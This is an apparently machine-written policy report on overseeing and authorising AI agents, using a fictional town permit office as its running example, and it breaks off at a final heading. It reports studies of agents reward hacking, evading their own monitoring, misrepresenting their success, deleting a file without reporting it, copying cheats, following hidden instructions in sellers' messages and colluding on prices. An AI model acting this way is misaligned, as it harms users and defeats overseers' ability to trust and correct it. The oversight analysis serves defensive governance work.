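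The main document on identity is NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a demonstration project. Its questions include how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information an organisation needs to identify one. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*.

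*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later phases may. The project could therefore help Eastmoor manage its own permit agent, but wouldn't help it decide whether to trust an agent that a resident sends.

Other NIST publications deal with related security problems. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply to online accounts in general. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December.

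NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their authority. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume work. Breaking an implicit limit can count as an incident, so an operator can't dismiss one just because no written rule mentioned the action. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

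NIST's autumn publications on incidents and attacks use "super intelligence" or "SI" where its earlier documents used "AI". A buyer may therefore see "SI agent", which means much the same as "AI agent".

Forkast's *What is agent identity* reported that several efforts to standardise agent identity were converging by the middle of the year, but that no single standard had been ratified. If a supplier says its agents meet "the NIST standard for agent identity", the buyer should ask which document it means.

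### Methods in use and methods in papers

Buyers also need to know which of these controls are available now. Some companies already use policy engines, programs that allow or block each action according to fixed rules. Joshi and colleagues argue that these engines are too limited because they have no built-in way to attach duties to a permission or to decide which of two conflicting rules applies. Their system does both, but part of its credential check is simulated. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's identity to its model, its behaviour and a responsible human, so that others could detect if someone secretly swapped the model.

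| Method | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Give software limited access without a password | In use |
| SPIFFE | Give each program its own identity | In use |
| Policy engines such as Cedar and OPA | Allow or block each action | In use |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Make a stolen token harder to use | Specification available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Add details such as an amount to a request | Specification available |
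| Transaction Tokens | Carry limits along a chain of agents | Emerging specification |
| FIDO's work on agents | Tie a consumer's agent to its user | Early work |
| Joshi and colleagues' policy system | Add duties and settle conflicts between rules | Prototype |
| Ibrahim and Li's framework | Add delegation chains to existing permission systems | Tested on synthetic models |
| Kaul and colleagues' receipts | Let outsiders verify why an action went ahead | Research proposal |
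| Ramil and colleagues' identity framework | Detect a swapped model and name a responsible human | Research proposal |

Eastmoor can meet most of its needs with methods already in use. It can give each agent its own account, issue short-lived tokens, ask the bank to enforce the caps and store the log separately. Checking every action needn't slow the agent much, since decisions in Joshi and colleagues' prototype took less than ten milliseconds. Writing good rules and keeping them up to date will probably take far more effort.

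### Authority creep

Even careful limits on agents can be lost through a series of small changes. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial services firms that introduced agents to support people's decisions. Staff then gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements and raised the agents' limits, until the agents had powerful authority but the firms still governed them as cautious pilot projects. According to the account, no one made a bad decision, but no one had decided to give the agents that much authority.

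Suppose Eastmoor had never written down what its permit agent was allowed to do. In January, the agent drafts letters and a clerk approves each one. By March every letter has been fine, so the clerk starts approving them 20 at a time. In May the office lets the agent send approvals for areas under 10 square metres by itself, and in July, when the office is busy, it raises the limit to 20 square metres. In August a supplier's update adds refunds, which someone switches on because a colleague is on holiday. In September the refund limit rises from €80 to €500 to cover market traders' deposits. The agent can now issue refunds from the town's money, but its risk assessment still describes a tool for drafting letters.

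If a refund goes wrong, it may be hard to find out who authorised it. In the financial firms, product teams owned the model, engineers the infrastructure and compliance staff the policy, so no team could reconstruct the decision. Regulators may not catch the problem either. American banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, though they said each bank remained responsible for governing them.

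An office can reasonably give an agent more authority as the agent proves reliable, and would lose much of the benefit if it never did. But reliability at one task doesn't automatically justify giving the agent authority over another. For example, an agent that has written hundreds of correct letters may still refund the wrong person.

These reviews would catch most of the changes:

1. **Every month**, someone lists what the agent can actually do in the bank, the register and the email system, and compares the list with the signed document. Anything extra goes, including features that arrived in an update.
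2. **Every three months**, someone from outside the team compares the agent's current authority with what the office first approved. A comparison with the previous quarter would make each change look small. The reviewer also removes permissions that the agent hasn't used.
3. **Before certain changes**, staff repeat the screening and the loss calculation. These changes include a new kind of action, a higher limit, the loss of an approval gate and a different underlying model.
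4. **On the expiry date**, the agent goes back to drafting letters unless the responsible person signs a renewal.

In Eastmoor, the first monthly review after the update would have found the refunds. The higher seating limit would have ended on 30 September unless the head of permits had signed for it. The batch approvals in March are harder to catch because the agent's permissions didn't change. A reviewer can find them only by checking how long the clerk spends on each letter.

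## Keeping human oversight effective

*Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people can notice, stop, correct or reverse what an agent does. A clerk who approves letters 20 at a time is formally a human overseer, but batch approvals may achieve none of these things. Speed is part of the problem. If an agent acts every two seconds and a clerk needs three minutes to check one action, the agent takes 90 more actions before the clerk has finished.

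Nobody can follow work at that pace as it happens. A person can still set limits in advance, choose the few actions that the agent must get approval for, review some of the others later, and shut the agent down.

### What one reviewer can check

Suppose Eastmoor's agents take a total of 400 actions a day, and properly checking each one takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours. One reviewer with six hours a day would have 54 seconds per action, which is probably enough to see that a letter has the right name on it, but too little to compare it with the by-law. To check all 400 properly, the town would need four reviewers, and the 20 hours of checking would cost €600 a day at €30 an hour.

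The reviewer could instead check a random sample of 40, which takes two hours. If 1% of actions are wrong, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the reviewer has only a 33% chance of finding at least one error. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 300 actions, which would take 15 hours. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has an 18% chance of finding one in a sample of 40.

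Sampling works better over longer periods. After five days the reviewer has checked 200 actions and has an 87% chance of having found at least one error. The reviewer will probably find a steady fault within about a week, but by then nine in ten of the wrong letters will have gone out without review.

### Five forms of oversight

The costs below are for the same 400 actions, and assume that 30 of them are risky enough to need approval.

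| Form | What it catches | Cost per day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Any error the reviewer recognises, before it does harm | 20 hours, while the agent waits | Errors that a tired or trusting reviewer approves |
| Approval gates for risky actions | Errors in the 30 listed actions | 1.5 hours | Risks nobody listed, and small errors that add up |
| Sampling afterwards | Faults that recur | 2 hours for 40 actions | Most single errors, and harm already done |
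| Automated alerts | Suspicious actions, at any hour | Setting up, plus false alarms | Errors that look like normal work |
| Stop and undo functions | Further harm, once someone has noticed | Little, apart from drills | Harm before anyone noticed, and whatever nobody can reverse |

One reviewer can combine several of these. The 30 approvals and the sample of 40 take three and a half hours, which leaves two and a half hours for alerts and drills. Many of the organisations the OECD interviewed had set such checkpoints, but the plan works only if few actions need approval.

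Few of the actions that agents take in software seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions that customers' agents took using its Claude models. Claude itself, working from limited context, judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, about three of Eastmoor's 400 actions would be irreversible. But almost half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, whereas a permit office sends letters and money to outsiders all day, so its share would be much higher.

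Undo functions have limits too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 38.1% of them as recoverable losses, 17.1% as hard to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical, and found no real damage in most of the others. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in general use. They suggest that when an agent does something bad enough to complain about, reversing it is hard or impossible about a fifth of the time.

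### How often people catch a dangerous action

*Automation bias* and *approval fatigue* make human approval a weaker check on AI agents. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past. Approval fatigue occurs when people who have answered many requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

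An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested how well people resist both. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

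Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about five in six approved it even when they were fresh.

Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which uses an AI model to evaluate each action before it runs. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so adding human review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A second safeguard adds little protection if it mostly catches what the first already catches.

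Anthropic published the study to justify replacing approvals with the automated check. The testers had little reason to care about code that wasn't theirs, and someone whose own database was at stake might look harder. They also answered a long stream of mostly harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence about an official who reviews three requests a day. Nobody reviewed the same commands from a human colleague, so the experiment can't distinguish trust in the machine from ordinary carelessness.

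### How users approve and interrupt agents

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of all requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for individual steps. They seem to read the plan and then approve the steps without much scrutiny. Some of the difference may reflect users' preferences, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list files.

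Many users no longer approve each request an agent makes, which gradually expands what agents can do without permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's study of autonomy. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

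That is plausible, but the logs don't show how many serious errors the interruptions prevented. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Somebody also has to be there to step in. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

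People also appeared to be less involved in complex work, with involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help when an agent is unsure, but it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### What automated alerts miss

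Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, and they raise few false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, Eastmoor would have one or two false alarms a day.

The same tests included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed an action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check is arguably worse.

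The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar point about the newer version in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such limits on an agent's authority work even when nobody is supervising it.

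Counts of misbehaviour that depend on automated monitors are probably too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures on cheating by AI models as lower bounds for this reason. Agents have also sometimes weakened or evaded their own monitoring. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In another 2% or so, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. A supervisor who reads only the agent's closing summary would miss those cases.

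### How much cheating differs between models

How much oversight an agent needs depends partly on the model it uses. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the job properly, or does something it shouldn't to finish the job. In one test, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

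Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for several more of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
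| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's three models range from 8% to 63%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its rate. Small differences between models mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

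Eastmoor shouldn't multiply its 400 actions by these percentages, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that most permit applications don't. But if a supplier replaces the model, the office should treat the old error rate as out of date and go back to checking a larger sample until it has measured the new rate.

When agents share their work, cheating may spread even after a reviewer catches it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 20,111 agents in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer who marks a bad result "rejected" but leaves it in the shared record may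 be showing other agents how to cheat. It seems safer to delete the result from what agents can read and keep a copy for auditors.

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

The EU AI Act imposes oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Eastmoor's pavement-seating agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides housing claims probably would be, because the Act also lists eligibility for essential public benefits.

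Article 14 requires the provider (roughly, the "developer" in other literature on this subject) to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system and to keep its logs. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) points out that the deployer remains free to organise its own staff for this.

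These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay covers most of the Act's Chapter III, which contains both articles.

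Neither article sets a minimum review time per decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A town could appoint a trained reviewer, allow 54 seconds to review each action and still argue that it had complied.

Singapore's guidance is voluntary but more specific. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated it in mid-2026. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It asks organisations to require approval for four kinds of action:

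- high-stakes ones, such as final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending messages or paying money
- unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- any others that the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain price

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. If the reviewer is unreachable, the agent's action should fail by default. In one of the framework's case studies, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language before it asks for approval.

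IMDA recommends detecting rubber-stamping by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. Both measures are easy to collect, but a low rejection rate could result from a careless reviewer or a good agent, and the framework's indicators aren't always enough to determine which.

Its list would also be hard for a permit office to use. If every message and payment needed approval, the reviewer would have to check most of Eastmoor's 400 actions and would again have less than a minute for each. The office could shorten the list by making some actions reversible. For example, it could hold routine letters until the next morning, so a clerk who finds a fault in the sample could still stop the whole batch.

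### Whether people should approve every consequential act

Most participants in the Global Dialogues wanted agents to ask before taking high-stakes actions. This matters because a wrongly refused housing claim, for example, can leave a family homeless before a sample check or alert reveals the mistake, so someone should review the refusal before it goes out.

Some evidence supports this view. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgement when a request is worth reading. Automated checks still miss a substantial minority of dangerous actions. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

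Critics reply that constant approval produces rubber-stamping, which can be worse than no approval because everyone believes someone has checked. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The experiment with planted commands is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

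The critics have the better evidence about frequent approvals. Neither side has much evidence about rare ones, where a qualified official gets a handful of requests a day, has time to read them and is accountable for the result. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning officials to review 5, 50 or 400 requests a day, with the same planted errors in each group. If officials with 5 requests caught most of the errors, approval gates would be worth having as long as requests stayed rare. If they caught as few as Anthropic's testers did, institutions would have to stop relying on approval for protection, even for their most serious decisions.

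Approval can matter for other reasons. Residents in the Cambridgeshire dialogue wanted a named person to be responsible for every use of AI, and a claimant may reasonably want a decision from someone who will listen to an objection. An official with 54 seconds per case can sign the letter but doesn't really have time to listen to objections.

People also disagree about who should choose the form of oversight. Wang argues that developers should limit what their models can do, but that the organisation that bears the consequences should have the final say over each important action, since the developer doesn't know that organisation's contracts, local rules or customers. The paper recommends a control system from Wang's own earlier work, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Changes to default settings show why it matters who chooses. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the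 default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Administrators can fix the setting for their organisation, but a small office that relied on the old default and never fixed it could lose its approval step without deciding to.

### Testing whether oversight works

The readiness tests included letters with planted mistakes. A few design choices decide whether the result means anything:

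1. **Change only what the reviewer sees**, as Anthropic did.
2. **Vary the difficulty.** Some letters should have the wrong name, and others should cite the repealed by-law.
3. **Spread the tests over the day.** Reviewers may do much worse in the last hour than in the first.
4. **Keep them rare.** Ten a week among 2,000 actions is one in 200. If every tenth letter is a test, reviewers will be more alert than usual.
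5. **Tell staff that tests happen, but not when.** A low score is usually a reason to change the workload before blaming the reviewer.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors staff catch. If they catch eight, the true rate could be about 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%, so the office should combine five weeks of results before drawing conclusions.

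The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers who look at every letter catch 30% of the planted errors and find six real ones in the same month. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the agent probably made about 20 and 14 went out, so counting only the six would greatly understate its error rate.

In a stop drill, the office should record when the alert appears, when a person reads it, when that person decides to act and when the agent's last action goes through. Recording each time separately shows where the delay is, which matters because a faster stop button won't help if the alert sits unread for two hours. An agent that takes 400 actions over an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour, would complete about 158 in the 3 hours 10 minutes that Eastmoor needed in its drill, and about eight in ten minutes. At least one drill should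 take place at night.

Other tests are just as easy to run. Staff can disconnect the approval system and see whether the agent waits or carries on. They can use the agent's account to request a harmless action that it isn't authorized to take, and time how long it takes for someone to ask about it. They can also pick 20 of yesterday's actions, try to reverse them on a copy of the system, and count how many can't be fully undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

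The drill results should determine how much authority the agent keeps. If reviewers catch only three in ten planted errors and stopping the agent takes three hours, Eastmoor could lower the daily refund limit that afternoon and raise it again once a later drill goes better.

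## Preparing markets and public services for citizens' agents

Eastmoor can lower its own agent's refund limit in an afternoon, but it can't change the settings of an agent that a resident sends. When people use agents to deal with shops, banks and public bodies, the institution doesn't set the agent's instructions and usually can't see them. For each request, it has to work out whether an agent is acting, whom the agent represents, what that person authorised, and how to undo the action if it was a mistake.

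### Switching an energy contract

Suppose Maria pays €1,500 a year for electricity. She tells her agent to move her to another supplier if she would save at least €100 in the first year, on a fixed price lasting no more than 12 months. The agent reads her bills, compares tariffs and finds one at €1,320. Her current supplier charges €60 for leaving early, so she would save €120. The agent accepts the terms, passes on her bank details and tells her it has finished.

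Maria made one decision, but the agent took several steps that she would once have taken separately. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the forum of Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, calls this the "bundling" of actions. It asks whether consumers understand what they are handing over and when the agent will come back to them.

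The new supplier can ask on its order form whether software is placing the order. It should then check that Maria holds the account, because if the contract is in her husband's name, her agent has no authority to end it. The order can also state what Maria has authorised her agent to accept, in a form the supplier's system can read, much like the limits on Eastmoor's payments agent. The system would then reject a 24-month contract even if the agent accepted one.

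Maria's authority should show the supplier which kinds of contract she allows, but her price limit should stay with the agent. A supplier that knew she wanted to save at least €100 could work out that she would accept €1,340, and charge her €20 more.

Consumers in Britain and the European Union can generally cancel a contract made online within 14 days, but Maria's old tariff may have closed by the time she cancels. If the supplier messages her directly and starts the new contract only after the 14 days, she can cancel before any switch has happened. The delay costs her about €7 in lost savings.

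Suppliers also have to prepare for many agents choosing the same offer at once. If 50,000 households' agents choose the same cheap tariff on the same morning and the supplier has bought enough energy for only 5,000, it needs a published limit on the offer and a way to close the offer within minutes.

### Applying for a benefit

Daniel asks his agent to apply for housing support. It collects his payslips, bank statements and rental contract and fills in the form, which ends with a declaration that everything is true. If the agent makes that declaration for him but has missed a second job, Daniel could later face a demand for repayment or even an accusation of fraud over a statement he never read.

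Benefits agencies already have rules for relatives, charity advisers and legal guardians who act for claimants, and they can build on these rules for AI agents. An AI agent needs narrower authority than a guardian when the claimant can still make their own decisions.

| What to settle | Energy supplier | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Ask on the order form | Ask on the claim form, and accept the claim either way |
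| Whom does it represent? | The account holder | The claimant, or someone with legal power to act for the claimant |
| What did the person authorise? | Certain kinds of contract | Preparing and sending a claim, but not changing the bank account it pays into |
| How can the act be undone? | Cancel within 14 days, before the switch | Correct or withdraw the claim without penalty, keeping the original date |

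The agency should show Daniel a one-page summary of the facts that decide his claim and ask him to confirm them. He should do this in an identity app that requires his fingerprint rather than through an emailed link, because an agent that can read his email can also click the link. People who can't use such an app should be able to confirm by phone or in person. Confirming the facts himself protects Daniel even if the agent never identified itself as an agent.

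The decision should go to Daniel as well as to the agent. If he has a month to appeal and the only copy is in the agent's inbox, he could lose the right to object because of a software fault.

### Britain's planned agent for public services

The UK government's August 2025 press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* announced an agent that would complete forms and applications and book appointments with public services. The government planned to spend six to twelve months building a prototype with AI companies, starting with employment and skills. If the prototype worked, the government would try other life events such as moving home, where one agent might update a person's driving licence and electoral registration and find them a new doctor. Using the agent would be "entirely optional", and the government would own the product.

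In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to help build and pilot the assistant, starting with people looking for work. The plan depends on an evaluation at each stage, and even if every stage succeeds, the national rollout will begin no earlier than late 2027. A department that wants to prepare for agents shouldn't wait for the assistant, because residents can already use private agents to deal with public services.

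A government-built agent makes it easier to confirm who the user is and what they have approved, since the state controls both the agent and the service it deals with. But it also divides the agent's loyalty between the user and the state. If a benefits agency wrongly refuses Daniel's claim, a good agent would tell him to appeal and help him write the letter. Before the rollout, somebody outside government should test whether the government's agent does this, using made-up claimants with strong grounds for appeal.

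### What happens to the queue

Daniel's form takes two hours to fill in by hand and two minutes with an agent. Suppose the office used to receive 100 applications a week and had enough staff to decide 110, at one hour each. If the easier process triples applications to 300 and staffing stays the same, the backlog grows by 190 a week.

| Weeks after the change | Applications waiting | Wait for a new applicant |
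|---|---|---|
| 4 | 760 | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 1,900 | 17 weeks |
| 26 | 4,940 | 45 weeks |
| 52 | 9,880 | 90 weeks |

Applicants as a group now spend 10 hours a week on forms, down from 200. Whether they are better off depends on who the extra applicants are. Suppose 80 of the original 100 were eligible, and 60 of the 200 new applications come from eligible people whom the old form had put off. In that case, the two-hour form was keeping out people who needed the money, and an agent helps them claim it.

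But only 140 of the 300 applications now come from eligible people. If staff still decide 110 a week in the order they arrive, about 51 of those will be from eligible people, down from 80 before. Fewer eligible people will then be paid each week, even though more of them are applying.

Even a temporary surge can leave a backlog that lasts for years. If applications fell back to 100 a week after ten weeks, the office would have only ten spare decisions a week to clear a backlog of 1,900, which would take more than three and a half years.

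To keep up with 300 applications in the same 110 hours, staff would have to decide each one in 22 minutes. Ordinary software can help by limiting each person to one open claim and by returning, rather than refusing, forms with missing documents. If that removed 120 applications a week, staff would have 37 minutes for each of the rest. The agency might save more time by using records it already holds, so that officials don't have to check a payslip when the tax office has the salary on record. It could also handle applications from people at risk of eviction first.

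Charging a fee would shorten the queue, but it would deter the people the benefit is for. Making the form slow to fill in again would mostly hurt people without agents.

The office should also expect more enquiries. If 1,900 waiting applicants each have an agent that checks progress once a day, staff will receive 1,900 messages a day, which is more than they can answer. A status page that software can read would make nearly all of these messages unnecessary. Agents will also make it easier to object to planning applications and appeal against refusals, so a council should work through the same table for each of those queues before opening them to agents. The tripling is an assumption, and the real figure could be much lower. A trial with a few hundred claimants would give a better estimate.

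### Whether better agents get better terms

When both sides of a deal use agents, the outcome may depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, and at what price. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and haggled with the others in a week-long market on the office messaging system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal.

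Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over their belongings afterwards. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an employee bought a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

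In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

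Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. A consumer therefore can't make up for a weak agent by giving it better instructions, at least in a market like this one.

The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and Anthropic benefits from a finding that stronger models get better deals because it sells the stronger model. The gap between Opus and Haiku may not match the gap between any two agents people use today. Still, random assignment makes it likely that the models caused the difference. The participants' inability to notice a bad deal is more worrying, because customers who don't know they are losing won't complain or switch.

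Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from November 2025, suggests that sellers may win business by means other than a good offer. In one version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly preferred the first acceptable proposal, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as better quality. Agents running on some models also paid sellers that had hidden instructions in their messages. The customers and businesses were all artificial, and newer models may resist these tricks better, but sellers that learn that speed wins will spend money on replying faster.

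A regulator could check agents sold to the public in the same way. It could give each agent the same 200 shopping tasks with known best answers, and publish how much more than the best price its users would have paid. This would tell consumers something that the participants in Project Deal couldn't work out for themselves.

### Who pays the agent's provider

A very capable agent can still serve someone other than its user. Suppose the company behind Maria's agent earns €50 each time it sends a customer to the supplier charging €1,320 a year. Another supplier charges €1,280 and pays no commission. If the agent picks the first, Maria pays €40 more a year. She still saves more than the €100 she asked for, so she has no reason to look further.

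Comparison websites have the same conflict, but their users can at least see a list. DRCF expects people to leave more of the searching and comparing to their agents, which it calls "choice outsourcing". Where platforms own the agents or pay for them, the agents' default rankings could steer users towards a few options. Businesses would then compete more for the agent's recommendation than on price or quality.

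The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has warned in its work on delegation to AI assistants that people who rely on an assistant for advice as well as errands give its provider influence over their choices, and that this influence may be hard to detect. An agent that knows Maria worries about power cuts could describe the expensive supplier as "more reliable" without breaking any of her instructions.

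Disclosure, which DRCF suggests might help, probably wouldn't help much here, because Maria delegated the task to avoid reading the details. A more useful disclosure would put the cost in her terms, such as "a tariff €40 cheaper was available, and we earn nothing from it". Governments could go further and ban commissions for agents that claim to act for the user, as some already do for certain financial advisers. Providers would then need another source of income, and a subscription would exclude people who can't pay it. A middle course is to allow commissions but require providers to ignore them when ranking offers, and to let the regulator test this by changing the commission and checking whether the ranking changes.

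### Lock-in, collusion and decisions that are hard to contest

The DRCF paper sets out possible developments for discussion and isn't a statement of policy. The DRCF's four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying with it however autonomous its agent is.

**Lock-in.** An agent that has handled Maria's bills for two years holds information about her habits, accounts and limits. If she can't take that information elsewhere, she may stay with the agent even when another would get her better deals. DRCF also sees the opposite effect on other services, which agents make easier to compare and leave. Maria could find it easier to change her energy supplier, for example. Standards for moving data between agents are beginning to appear. A public body can support them by accepting any agent that meets its published requirements and by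 not designing its forms around one company's product.

**Collusion.** Sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. DRCF cites experiments in which agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. If three energy suppliers each let an agent set their prices, each agent could learn that the others match its price cuts, and stop cutting. These results come from simulations and are not evidence that this is already happening in shops. A more speculative worry is that agents might develop hidden ways to coordinate. Each agent could look harmless on its own, so an authority would have to study the whole market. Businesses can prepare by recording why each price changed and by testing a pricing agent against copies of itself before using it.

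**Contesting decisions.** Suppose the new supplier's agent refuses Maria a refund because the payment company's agent reported that she had never paid. Maria's own agent made the payment using data from her bank. Any of the four organisations could have caused the error, and each can refer her to another. Respondents to DRCF's call for views described how a flaw in one agent can spread through connected systems, making it hard to tell where it started. DRCF suggests that "transparency agents" might one day keep track of such transactions. A simpler rule would help now, requiring the business that refused the refund to accept the complaint, find out what happened and have a person answer Maria, even if another organisation was at fault.

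British data protection law already requires meaningful human involvement in some automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A retailer's refusal to give a small refund will often fall outside this requirement, so the complaints route matters more for most everyday disputes.

### Whether websites may block people's agents

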